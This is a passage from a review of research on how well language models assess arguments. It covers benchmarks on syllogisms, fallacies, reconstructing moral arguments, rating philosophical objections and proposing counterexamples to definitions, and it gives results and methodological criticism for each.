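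Research teams used this in a 2026 competition on judging syllogisms regardless of their content, run by SemEval, a series of shared tests for language technology. The competition's measure of belief bias avoids the imbalance above because it compares plausible with implausible conclusions separately among valid and invalid arguments. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) scored perfectly on the main English task without relying on a language model to judge validity. Their system used a pattern-matching program and a language model to extract each syllogism's form, then looked the form up in the list of 24.

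*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) likewise found that a small model, Qwen 3 4B, judged syllogisms poorly and was easily swayed by their content, but was useful for translating them into formulas that a logic program could check. A small model can thus often identify the form of an argument without basing its verdict on that form. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2026) found that the relation between models' internal representations of validity and plausibility predicts how strongly content affects their answers. Adjusting those representations to separate the two concepts reduced the effect and made the models more accurate.

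Even the list of valid forms depends on a convention. One example is the argument that all dragons breathe fire, everything that breathes fire is dangerous, and so some dangerous things are dragons. Traditional logic assumes that dragons exist, so it counts the argument as valid. Modern logic does not assume this, so it rejects the argument's form and eight more of the 24. A model that follows the modern convention would lose marks on a test that uses the traditional one.

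No one seems to have published belief-bias scores for the leading models of 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro already made almost no errors on such short arguments, so we would learn little about a newer model's limits from its score on them.

### Fallacies in conversation

In conversation, models often encounter bad arguments that no one has asked them to assess. *Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan et al., 2026) introduces LoFa, a benchmark that measures whether such arguments change a model's answers. It contains 1,952 factual questions, each with about ten fallacious arguments, one for each of ten fallacies. For example, a model correctly answers that oxygen is the most abundant element in the Earth's crust. It then reads that silicon must be the most abundant because sand is mostly silicon dioxide. This is a hasty generalisation, and even silicon dioxide contains more oxygen than silicon.

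The tester first asks the model each question and drops those it answers incorrectly. The tester then asserts the false answer without giving a reason, and drops the questions on which the model accepts it. For each remaining question, the tester presents up to three fallacious arguments, repeating the question after each. The main score, LFR@3, is the share of these remaining questions on which the model has not switched to the false answer after the third argument. Answers that express uncertainty count as not switching.

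Llama 3.1's average score rose with size, from 60% for the smallest version to 77% for the largest. GPT-4 scored about 84% and DeepSeek-V3 89%. These models are old, so their scores are probably a poor guide to current ones. Weaknesses also differed between model families. The largest Llama scored only 29% on equivocation, which changes the meaning of a word partway through an argument. GPT-4 did well on that fallacy but was weakest on appeals to authority in all four sets of questions, with scores from 39% to 79%.

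Shen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's deference to authority may be a side effect of preference training. That would fit the training-signal explanation, but they did not test a base model, so the suggestion has no direct support. On one set of questions, telling GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score by 7 to 13 points for most fallacies, but its score for appeals to authority fell by about 2. GPT-4 therefore already had some of the reasoning ability without further training.

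It is unclear how much the fallacies themselves helped persuade the models. Shen and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-R1, invent false facts in support of each wrong answer, and the arguments used those facts. A model might accept a wrong answer because it believes the invented facts, even if it would recognise the reasoning as bad. The bare assertion in the earlier step doesn't rule this out, because it contains no such facts. A further test could present the same invented facts in a valid argument. If that persuaded the models just as often, the fallacies would be adding little. Asking the models separately whether each argument is valid would also show whether they are persuaded by arguments they can recognise as bad.

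### Reconstructing an argument

A philosopher has to work out what an essay's argument is before judging whether it is valid. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could do this first step. The model extracted arguments from three Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles on the main theories in ethics (consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics) and restated each argument as premises and a conclusion. Experts rejected about a third of these reconstructions, for instance because the premises did not support the conclusion.

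Each remaining argument could become two questions, both of which include a passage from the source. The forward question gives the premises and asks for the conclusion, and the backward question does the reverse.

Kierans and colleagues illustrate the questions with the experience machine, a thought experiment about a device that guarantees maximum pleasure and no pain but cuts its user off from reality. The argument has three premises:

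1. If pleasure and pain were all that mattered, it would be irrational to refuse the machine.
2. It is not irrational to refuse it.
3. Refusing is rational because friendship, knowledge and achievement have value apart from the pleasure they bring.

The conclusion is that pleasure is not the only thing of intrinsic value, meaning value for its own sake.

Another language model, acting as grader, compares the answer with the reference argument and decides which claims match. Precision is the share of the model's claims that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference claims that the model found. F1 combines them in a single number:

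F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer to a backward question has three premises, and the model lists five, including two of those three. Precision is 2/5, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.5. F1 reaches 1 only if the model finds every reference claim and adds no others, and low precision or low recall pulls it down.

Twelve models scored between 0.39 (DeepSeek-R1) and 0.51 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Every model scored higher on backward questions than on forward ones, by about 0.08 on average. Kierans and colleagues suggest this is because a model can find the premises in the passage but has to combine several of them to reach the conclusion. Naming the theory, defining its concepts or supplying the whole article hardly helped.

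### Format and grading

These scores may mean that models often fail to understand standard arguments in ethics, but they could also reflect how the models answered. Kierans and colleagues first considered whether the models were declining to engage with theories they had learned to resist, but found no sign of this in Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning. They did find that models often listed three to six conclusions on forward questions, where the reference contains one. A model that includes the right conclusion every time has perfect recall, but its F1 is 0.5 if it lists three and 0.29 if it lists six. Long lists alone could produce scores in the range that most of the models reached.

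Listing so many conclusions was partly reasonable, because the instructions asked for all the conclusions that the premises support. Models also lost marks because of how the grader matched claims. If the reference conclusion was that deception and breaking promises are both wrong, a model might list these as two conclusions. The grader often matched neither one to the reference and gave an F1 of 0, although together they were correct. Stating a conclusion more generally than the reference did also lost marks.

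Kierans and colleagues then ran three follow-up experiments on five models, most of them newer. In the first, they changed the answer format. Telling the models how many premises to give on backward questions had the largest effect. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 0.510 to 0.662, and three other models gained between 0.14 and 0.18. When a model gives the right number of premises, precision and recall are equal as long as each claim has at most one match, so 0.662 means Claude found about two thirds of the reference premises.

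Asking for a single conclusion on forward questions gave less consistent results. GPT-5.1's F1 score rose to 0.667, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell to 0.200. With one answer and one reference conclusion, F1 is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so Gemini's answer matched the reference a fifth of the time.

In another experiment, a short explanation of what counts as a conclusion raised most models' scores. On one version of the questions, GPT-5.1 rose from 0.586 to 0.660 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.463 to 0.558. The explanation probably clarified the grading criteria rather than improving the models' ability to follow moral arguments.

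Each model scored between 0.65 and 0.68 in its best condition. Kierans and colleagues chose these conditions after seeing the results, so luck raises the figures somewhat. A fairer comparison gives every model the same instructions, which explain the scoring and, when a question asks for premises, say how many there are. The average then rose from 0.51 to 0.58. GPT-5.1 led by about 0.09, almost entirely because it scored 0.73 on forward questions, where the others scored between 0.44 and 0.52. Format therefore explains much of the poor first result, but perhaps not all the differences between models.

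### Memory or inference

In the remaining follow-up, Kierans and colleagues removed the source passage from the forward questions, and most models did about as well or better without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose by 0.13 to 0.27, depending on the version of the question, and GPT-5.1's rose from 0.544 to 0.679 on one version. Claude's scores changed little. Kierans and colleagues conclude that models know these famous arguments from training and that the passage can distract them into listing extra claims.

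A model that gives the right answer without the source passage could be either remembering the argument or inferring the conclusion from the premises. Memory may well explain the result, since the experience machine appears in many textbooks and lecture notes. But the argument's first two premises together imply that pleasure and pain are not all that matters, and a model could work this out without having seen the thought experiment before.

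The backward questions would test memory better if they left out the passage. Many different premises could support the claim that pleasure is not the only thing of intrinsic value, so a model that produced this particular thought experiment would almost certainly be remembering it. New arguments about invented theories would test inference better, because a model could not remember the answer. Kierans and colleagues caution that reconstructing known arguments does not show that a model can apply a theory to a new case. Neither these tests nor the tests of validity assess the inferences in an essay that a model wrote itself, so they leave open how well models argue unaided.

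The grading limits what even the improved scores can show. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the models under test. Its agreement with a human rater had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, this corresponds to agreement on 76% of the judgements. Kierans and colleagues chose this grader because it agreed best with human marks on answers from two other models, so it may misjudge answers written in a different style.

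A single annotator built the reference set, and no philosophers answered the questions for comparison, so it is unclear whether 0.65 is a poor score. An expert could also lose marks on the experience machine. The third premise alone supports the conclusion, because if friendship has value apart from pleasure, then pleasure is not the only thing of value. A philosopher who gave only that premise would state a valid argument but receive an F1 of 0.5.

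## Rating objections to philosophical positions

Cooper and colleagues built their dataset to measure how well models judge whether objections to an argument succeed. It has 951 critiques of 442 short texts, which the researchers call positions, on subjects including ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Most of the positions come from books, blogs, magazines and students' coursework, and models wrote about half of the critiques. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of them and five colleagues rated smaller shares, typically spending 5 to 15 minutes on a short critique.

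The researchers assume that people can often agree on the quality of an argument even when they disagree about its conclusion. Nobody can mark a model right or wrong for accepting utilitarianism, roughly the view that people should bring about the greatest total well-being. Suppose, though, that Alice defends utilitarianism only for a finite world, and Bob objects that it fails when the amount of well-being is infinite. Utilitarians and their opponents can agree that Bob's objection is irrelevant to Alice's claim.

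### Seven ratings for each critique

The raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions, which differ in how far a reader can check them.

| Dimension | What the rater estimates | How checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The share of the critique that is true | Largely, for claims about logic or established fact |
| Single issue | Whether the critique makes one objection or several independent ones | Largely |
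| Dead weight | The share of the critique that adds nothing to the criticism | Partly |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down the meaning | Partly |
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false | Partly, if the position has an explicit structure |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes the claims it attacks | Mostly a matter of judgement |
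| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered | A matter of judgement |

Correctness comes closest to being checkable. Raters had to verify logical claims wherever that was practical and factual claims wherever it was easy. But when a critique relied on what seems intuitive, they combined their own intuition with a guess about most people's. A critique can score 1 for correctness and still be useless if it makes only weak claims or quibbles over details.

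A critique's dead weight includes sentences that seem to have content but convey nothing, such as the complaint that a position "doesn't engage with the nuanced complexities of the issue" when the writer doesn't name any. Bad arguments don't count as dead weight, and false content lowers the critique's correctness score instead.

Centrality can sometimes be calculated. Suppose a position gives two independent reasons for its conclusion, each with a 50% chance of being true, and either would be enough. The conclusion then has a probability of 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. Refuting one reason lowers this by a third, to 50%, so a critique that attacks only that reason has a centrality of about 1/3. Philosophers rarely state such probabilities, so the rater usually has to estimate them.

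Strength uses a similar scale. A strength of 0.5 means the critique halves the confidence of someone who had found the attacked claims convincing. Multiplying centrality by strength gives the extent to which the critique refutes the whole position. Cooper and colleagues score models using only this product, because it is often unclear whether a critique refutes something minor or fails to refute something major.

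### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers since David Hume have held that premises describing how things are cannot by themselves establish what anyone ought to do. One position in the dataset is a supposed counterexample, with characters from P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

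The argument is valid, and the position's author presents both premises as purely descriptive. But according to one critique, the argument fails to derive an "ought" from an "is", because premise 1 already contains an "ought".

This is a mistake, because premise 1 only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and the word "ought" occurs inside the belief. Someone who thinks nobody has any moral obligations can accept the premise, and so can someone who thinks Bertie ought to stay single. In the same way, a geologist can agree that Aunt Dahlia believes the Earth is flat.

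A better critique attacks premise 2. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then whenever she believes that someone ought to do something, they ought to do it, which is a moral claim. Three raters gave this critique 1.00 for both strength and correctness. One could still quibble that premise 2 would create no obligations if Aunt Dahlia had no moral beliefs, so classifying it as moral takes some interpretation. Seeing the mistake about premise 1, by contrast, only requires asking what someone who accepts that premise must also accept.

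The same raters gave the critique of premise 1 between 0 and 0.20 for correctness and between 0 and 0.10 for strength. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave it 1.0 for correctness and 0.9 for strength. Its justification noted that the premise describes a belief and is "grammatically descriptive", but then said that the premise "smuggles in normative content" and called this a well-known fallacy. The model had stated the fact that defeats the critique and then treated it as support. It gave reasons for its verdict on each dimension, but its reasoning relied on a false claim about a point that a reader can nearly settle by logic alone.

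Even on this point the experts' scores involve some judgement. The critique also correctly states that the argument is valid, and its conclusion that the argument doesn't bridge the gap is true if the objection to premise 2 works. A simple count of true statements would give it well over 0.20. The raters gave these statements little or no credit because the rubric weights an error by its importance to the critique, but no weighting would justify a score of 1.0.

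Cooper and colleagues chose this example from Opus 4's largest errors, but they describe it as fairly typical of the failures that worked examples in the prompt sometimes prevent, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. They do not report asking Opus 4 directly whether premise 1 implies that anyone ought to do anything. A correct answer would mean that Opus 4 can draw the distinction but failed to apply it when rating the critique. Its own description of the premise suggests that it might answer correctly.

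### How far the experts agreed

The paper includes several raters' scores for five critiques, three of them on other subjects.

| Critique | Correctness | Centrality × strength | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt Dahlia: premise 1 contains an "ought" | 0.00–0.20 | 0.00–0.10 | 0.00–0.05 |
| Aunt Dahlia: premise 2 is a moral claim | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95–1.00 |
| Approval voting still requires strategy | 0.96–1.00 | 0.21–0.34 | 0.27–0.35 |
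| Lack of money or ability restricts freedom | 0.34–0.95 | 0.30–0.83 | 0.35–0.78 |
| People have a right to choose where they live | 0.75–0.87 | 0.20–0.70 | 0.13–0.70 |

Approval voting lets people vote for as many candidates as they approve of. The critique is that someone who likes two candidates almost equally still has to think about tactics before approving both. The raters agreed that this is true but that it refutes only part of the case for approval voting.

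Raters disagreed about the last two critiques. One opposes the view that only active interference by others can make a person unfree. Its writer compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and argues that it would be odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Cooper gave this critique 0.34 for correctness, while three colleagues gave it between 0.90 and 0.95. The comparison works only for readers who share the intuition behind it. The same is true of counterexamples to definitions, which experts also disagree about.

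The other critique concerns a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by moving households. The raters agreed fairly well that the objection about people's freedom to choose where to live is mostly correct. They disagreed about its strength, because a supporter of the proposal has presumably already considered it and accepted the drawback.

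To compare ratings across the whole dataset, the researchers used a weighted sum of the differences between two sets of ratings. Unless Cooper had rated the critique as very unclear, the loss was:

loss = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each term is the absolute difference on that dimension. For the critique of premise 1, Opus 4 and Cooper differed by 0.9 on the overall score, 0.9 on the product of centrality and strength, and 1 on correctness, and agreed on everything else. The loss is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10, or 0.73. The false claim about premise 1 caused the whole disagreement, but correctness accounts for less than a seventh of the loss.

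Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld both rated 209 of the critiques. Measured against Cooper's first ratings, Oesterheld's had an average loss of 0.139, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5, the best model in the paper. Two other colleagues, who rated different subsets, had losses of 0.159 and 0.151, compared with 0.204 and 0.211 for GPT-5. So GPT-5 was not far behind people who had worked on the same project and discussed the rubric. The losses measure only agreement with Cooper, whose ratings could be wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that other raters might have disagreed more.

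These averages mix checkable and judgement parts. The researchers had the data to separate them but published no model losses for individual dimensions, so readers cannot directly compare models' errors on correctness with their errors on centrality and strength. Such a comparison would also need to account for how much raters disagreed on each dimension, since the table suggests that they often, but not always, agree more easily on correctness.

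### Putting objections in order

The paper's main results are about how well models can tell better critiques from worse ones. For each pair of critiques of the same position, the ranking loss is 0 if the model's overall scores rank them in the same order as Cooper's. If the model reverses the order, the loss is the difference between her two scores, and if it scores them equally, the loss is half that difference.

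GPT-5 had an average loss of 0.080 over 856 pairs, followed by OpenAI's o3-pro at 0.083. Claude Opus 4 had a loss of 0.099 and GPT-4o 0.146, while random ratings gave 0.173. Random ratings should put half of the pairs in the wrong order, so the average difference between Cooper's scores must be about 0.35, twice the random loss. GPT-5 therefore misjudged about 23% of the pairs, weighted by the difference in quality.

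This measure can miss the kind of error that Opus 4 made, because a model can get a good ranking score while rating false objections highly, as long as it rates true ones higher. Cooper's overall scores for the two Aunt Dahlia critiques were 0 for the critique of premise 1 and 1 for the other. A model that rated the critique of premise 1 higher would receive the maximum loss of 1, but a model that gave it 0.9 and the other 0.95 would receive no loss.

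The choice of critiques also affects the scores. The researchers deliberately added model-written critiques that their best automated judges disagreed on or wrongly rated highly, which makes the dataset harder for models than a random sample would be. But the long critiques that the researchers wrote themselves were almost always strong, and the model-written ones were disproportionately weak. The researchers suspect that a judge could therefore do well by using differences in style, without following the arguments.

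Human raters ranked a small set of 52 critiques better than GPT-5 did. Measured against the average of the raters' final scores, their initial rankings had losses between 0.007 and 0.024, compared with 0.068 for GPT-5. However, GPT-5's margin of error was 0.07, and the comparison favours the raters because the average included their own revised scores.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

By August 2026 the dataset, called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combined it with two tests that need no expert opinion about each answer, DTBench and ACCoRD. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, and the other two tests make up 20% each. Most of the team work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and they collaborated with Anthropic.

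The index uses a different LMCA measure from the ranking loss. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes it as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. The benchmark's creators estimate that even an ideal judge would score about 85, because the experts' ratings are noisy.

DTBench tests decision theory, the study of rational choice, especially problems like Newcomb's. In the standard version, a very reliable predictor offers someone a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and the person may take the closed box or both. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because that choice is strong evidence that it contains the million. Causal decision theory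 recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is already in the boxes.

Philosophers still disagree about which decision theory is right, but many questions about such situations have definite answers. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) quotes a question from a similar set, in which Alice is about to play a version where she can see into both boxes, and the model has to say whether she should buy and wear a sleep mask. The mask could matter because, under evidential decision theory, she should take both boxes once she has seen what they contain, and the predictor would foresee this and leave out the million. Answering the question takes careful reasoning about the setup but doesn't require the model to decide which theory is correct.

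Epoch AI explains that DTBench scores models on 407 questions with objectively correct answers. Another 130 questions, which don't count towards the score, ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Training can change those attitudes with little effect on how well a model judges arguments. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to be more cautious with resources. All four then agreed somewhat less often with evidential decision theory, but their ability to rate critiques hardly changed.

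Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 questions correctly, compared with 40% for random guessing. As of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall index score, 73.6 ± 2.1. The index's estimated ceiling is about 91, calculated from its parts as 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100.

These figures also limit how well Fable 5 can have done on the rest of the index. Scores run from 0 for guessing to 100, so 98% on DTBench becomes (98 − 40)/(100 − 40), or about 97, and contributes about 19.3 points. Fable 5's total was below 73.6, which leaves at most 54.3 of the 80 points available for LMCA and ACCoRD, an average of about 68 out of 100. An ideal model would average about 89. (When Fable 5 refused a question, the researchers used Opus 5's answer, so the score belongs partly to Opus 5.)

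So a model can answer nearly every closed question about decision theory and still fall well short on the other two tests. ACCoRD is checkable, and Cooper and colleagues report that the best models remain well below its ceiling. These results therefore only partly fit the pattern in which the checkable parts are sound and the judgement parts are weak.

### Consistency when nobody knows the answer

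ACCoRD measures whether a model's answers to different questions are consistent. The probability that two claims are both true can't exceed the probability of either claim alone. Suppose one copy of a model gives a 30% probability that insects are conscious, and another gives 40% that both insects are conscious and that farming them is wrong. At least one of these answers is mistaken, and a grader can see this without knowing anything about insects.

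Models generated nearly 14,000 such constraints, of 18 types, and an automated process checked them. The index uses only the 567 that the researchers then checked and approved themselves. Some constraints concern probabilities and others the order of a model's preferences.

Consistency can be checked even when nobody can mark the answers individually. A DTBench question gives a model everything it needs, but a model answering one half of an ACCoRD constraint doesn't see the other half. An inference presented alone differs from an inference in an essay in the same way. Most models would surely accept P(A) ≥ P(A and B) if asked about the rule itself. Violating it may therefore show that they don't apply the rule to their own opinions, but it may also show that they have no settled opinions to apply it to.

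A model can also satisfy the constraints without understanding. If it gave every claim a probability of 50%, it would never violate this constraint. Oesterheld investigated whether consistency nevertheless correlates with good philosophical judgement. If it did, developers could train models by rewarding consistency on questions where they can't reward the right answer.

He made 398 slightly reworded versions of LMCA critiques and compared the scores models gave each original and its rewording. He measured inconsistency as the squared difference between a model's average scores for the two versions, divided by how much its scores vary across the dataset. The division prevents a model from seeming consistent just because it gives every critique about the same score.

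Better judges tended to be more consistent. Across 32 models, inconsistency had a correlation of 0.38 with the ranking loss. This excludes one extremely inconsistent model. Including it reduces the correlation to 0.19, which is too weak to distinguish from chance. GPT-4.1 Nano was among the most consistent models, but its ranking loss in the 2025 paper was 0.173, the same as for random ratings.

For training, it is more useful to test whether making one model more consistent also makes it a better judge. Oesterheld tried 116 combinations of prompt and sampling settings with GPT-5 Nano and found a correlation of 0.24 between consistency and quality of judgement, which is weak but unlikely to be due to chance. An incomplete version of the experiment with Claude Haiku 3 gave 0.03. Rewarding consistency might therefore improve philosophical judgement a little, but he had not trained a model to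 test this.

### Does reasoning training carry over?

If training with verifiable rewards in mathematics and code had taught models to check arguments in general, reasoning models should be better at rating critiques. The 2025 paper compares ten pairs of models in which one version "thinks" at length before answering and the other doesn't. Thinking reduced the ranking loss in six pairs, increased it in three and made no difference in one. The average reduction was about 0.001, compared with a gap of 0.093 between GPT-5 and random ratings.

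| Model | Loss without thinking | Loss with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |
| Mistral Small / Magistral Small | 0.165 | 0.150 |

Each loss has a margin of error of about 0.02, so none of these differences is convincing alone. Cooper and colleagues guess from them that training on mathematics and code does not generalise to conceptual questions.

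The evidence for that guess is weaker than it seems. The researchers used a standard prompt that asked every model to think step by step, so the versions without thinking also wrote out some reasoning before they gave a score. In most of the Anthropic and Google pairs, the researchers only turned the thinking setting on or off. Turning it off makes the answer shorter but doesn't undo the training, so anything the model learned from verifiable rewards could still help it. These pairs therefore test whether extra reasoning helps when the model answers, but provide little evidence about whether the training helped.

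The pairs from Mistral come closer to testing the effect of reasoning training, because Magistral is a separately trained reasoning version of the company's ordinary models. Both Magistral models did slightly better than their counterparts, by 0.015 for the small one and 0.004 for the medium one. Comparisons between other models are mixed. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, had a loss of 0.122, better than GPT-4o's 0.146 but worse than the 0.103 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no thinking mode. GPT-5 and o3-pro, which led the ranking, are reasoning models, but they were also among the newest and most capable models.

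The index doesn't show whether the result still holds for newer models, because the researchers ran every model at its maximum effort. They report that scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, a period when developers greatly expanded training with verifiable rewards. The rise is consistent with that training carrying over to philosophy, but larger models and better data could also have caused it. A cleaner test would follow Yin and colleagues' design and compare copies of one base model that differ only in the prompts and rewards used to train them. It would also score correctness separately from strength.

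Reasoning did help on a test of consistent values by MINT Lab, a philosophy research group. Models chose repeatedly between a fixed outcome, such as saving one alligator from death, and a series of increasingly good alternatives, such as higher levels of human happiness. As the alternative improves, a coherent model should never become less likely to choose it. On average, models' rankings met this standard only 59.5% of the time, and turning on reasoning generally raised the score. Reasoning may improve the coherence of a model's preferences more readily than its assessment of an objection, though the two results come from different tests and sets of models.

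## Proposing and checking counterexamples to definitions

Philosophers have tested definitions with counterexamples since Plato. In the *Republic*, Cephalus treats justice as paying one's debts, and Socrates asks about a friend who lends someone a weapon, goes mad and wants it back. Returning the weapon would pay the debt, but it wouldn't be just, so the definition has to be revised.

In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models find counterexamples to definitions and revise the definitions in response. One instance of a model (a separate run, with no access to the others) described a case that a definition would misclassify. Another instance revised the definition to deal with the case, and the cycle repeated. The researchers wrote a simple starting definition for each of 20 concepts, ten nouns and ten verbs. They defined a friend, for example, as "A person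 you like who also likes you".

Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, played both roles in six chains of ten rounds for each concept, which produced 1,200 counterexamples. In a second set of chains, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. In half of the chains, each model received all the earlier rounds, but this made almost no difference to the quality of the counterexamples.

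### Two questions about each case

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) defines a counterexample in mathematics as a case that meets a claim's conditions but makes the claim's conclusion false. For example, the function |x| refutes the claim that every continuous function is differentiable (has a definite slope at every point). The graph of |x| is unbroken but has a sharp corner at zero, and a mathematician can prove both facts.

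A counterexample to a definition works only if the case fits the definition as worded but isn't an instance of the concept, or is an instance but doesn't fit the definition. A reader can check whether the case fits by comparing it with the wording, but deciding whether it is an instance of the concept takes judgement.

| Case | Fits the definition as worded? | Instance of the concept? | Verdict |
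|---|---|---|---|
| A stressed professional who doesn't enjoy playing poker | No: a game is "an activity done for fun" | Yes | All five human raters and Opus accepted it |
| A rural family whose nearest neighbour is two miles away | Yes, if two miles counts as "close proximity" in the country | Yes | The human raters and Opus rejected it |
| Children's make-believe with no fixed rules | No, according to the counterexample | Disputed | Opus and one human accepted it; four humans rejected it |

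The model that proposed the rural family as a counterexample made a checkable mistake, because the definition of a neighbour already covered the case. But the check depends on a sensible reading of "close". If the definition had set a limit of one mile, the counterexample would have worked.

In the make-believe case, the raters disagreed about what a game is. Opus defended its verdict by claiming that developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary speakers all classify make-believe as a game. The appeal to game theorists is checkable, and it is weak. In game theory, a game consists of players, their possible strategies and the resulting payoffs, which gives little support to the idea that play without rules is a game. The human raters usually gave short verdicts, such as "classic!" or "edge case", without citing anyone.

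Sometimes raters can't tell whether a counterexample works until someone clarifies the definition. One definition of accusing was "to say someone did something wrong", and the proposed counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." One rater noted that the definition might mean saying that someone did something that is in fact wrong, or saying that what they did was wrong. The mother's remark might fit the first reading, but she doesn't explicitly say that leaving the milk out was wrong, as the second requires. Three of the other four raters accepted the counterexample, and the fourth thought the definition already handled it.

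Raters could label an invalid counterexample either "handled", if the definition already classified the case correctly, or "unclear", if the case was confusing, unrealistic or beside the point. Drucker and Mahowald reported the two labels together, so their results don't show how many counterexamples failed for a checkable reason. Counting "handled" cases separately would help but wouldn't settle this, because the label fits both the rural family and, for anyone who thinks make-believe isn't a game, the make-believe case. Raters would have to answer the two questions separately to show which one the model got wrong.

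### Opus and the human raters

The two researchers and three philosophy graduate students each rated the same 60 counterexamples from the first, third and fifth rounds of Opus's chains. They accepted 32% on average, while Opus accepted 60%. The published figures imply the following totals when the 300 human verdicts are compared with Opus's.

| | Human accepted | Human rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
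| Opus accepted | 84 | 96 | 180 |
| Opus rejected | 12 | 108 | 120 |

In 96 of the 108 disagreements, Opus accepted a counterexample that a human rejected. The human raters agreed with 90% of Opus's rejections but only 47% of its acceptances. Opus could still be a useful filter. Discarding everything it rejected would raise the human acceptance rate from 32% to 47% and lose only an eighth of the counterexamples that humans accepted.

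The raters also often disagreed with one another, so no single rater's verdict is a reliable standard. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 for pairs of humans and from 0.23 to 0.46 for Opus and each human. Opus therefore seems to distinguish better counterexamples from worse ones about as the humans do, but to accept them more readily. Opus's disagreements with the humans were so one-sided that ordinary differences between raters are unlikely to explain its leniency.

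Only Opus judged whole chains. It rated all 1,200 of its own counterexamples and a sample of 1,800 from the 6,000 in the mixed chains. Its acceptance rates are probably too high. Opus accepted 69% of its own counterexamples in the first round, 42% to 50% in the next two, and 17% to 30% from the sixth round on. In the mixed chains, the rate fell from 48% at the start to 9% at the end.

Some decline is a good sign, because a better definition has fewer counterexamples and a perfect one has none. The models were still asked for a counterexample every time. But the mixed chains suggest that the definitions had not become nearly perfect, so the decline may still count against the models.

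### Longer definitions without better accuracy

Over 50 rounds, the definitions in the mixed chains grew from an average of 11 words to 95. Opus rated their accuracy and conciseness from 1 to 5. Accuracy rose modestly in the first two rounds and then levelled off, while conciseness fell from 4.9 to 1.7. Although the models had instructions not to merely list exceptions, the later definitions increasingly read like lists of special cases.

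Bad counterexamples probably caused much of this growth. Opus judged only about a fifth of the counterexamples sampled from the mixed chains to be valid, so roughly 40 of the 50 repairs in a typical chain addressed a problem that didn't exist. The instructions required the repairing model to revise the definition, so even a model that recognised a bad counterexample had a reason to add another clause. Letting the model reject counterexamples would show whether it could recognise the bad ones.

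Some repairs also undid earlier ones. In Opus's own chains, the requirement that an expert understand principles, rather than just know a lot, was added and dropped about four times per chain. By contrast, giving up resentment stayed in almost every definition of forgiving.

Drucker and Mahowald suggest that models may treat length as a sign of quality. Preference training could have caused this if graders favoured longer answers, which would fit the training-signal explanation. But the experiment didn't vary training, and responding to 50 objections would tend to take more words anyway.

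Other experiments suggest that finding the fault is harder than fixing it. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave models 1,000 problems in subjects from law to mathematics, marked each answer against a checklist, and let the models revise up to four times. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by only 1.8 percentage points when it had to find its own mistakes. When told which checklist items they had missed, most of the larger models scored above 90% by the fifth attempt.

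Repairing a definition may be harder than fixing a missed checklist item, because the item often reveals part of the answer. A tester could have philosophers supply only valid counterexamples and have the models repair the definitions. If the definitions improved, bad counterexamples would be the main obstacle. If they still turned into lists, the models would also be poor at repair.

### Writing a case and judging it

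Opus accepted only 36% of the 1,200 counterexamples it had written itself. It seems to have some ability to check counterexamples that it doesn't apply when writing them, as the training-signal explanation predicts. But the low acceptance rate could have other causes.

One possible explanation is that judging a case is easier than inventing one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) uses the term "generation-verification gap" for the common finding that models are better at checking answers than at producing them. People often have the same difficulty, but a philosopher who thinks of a bad counterexample can discard it before sharing it. Opus might have done so too if the prompt had allowed it to answer that it had found none. If a model submitted far fewer bad cases when it could check its case and decline to answer, it would already have had the ability to screen them out.

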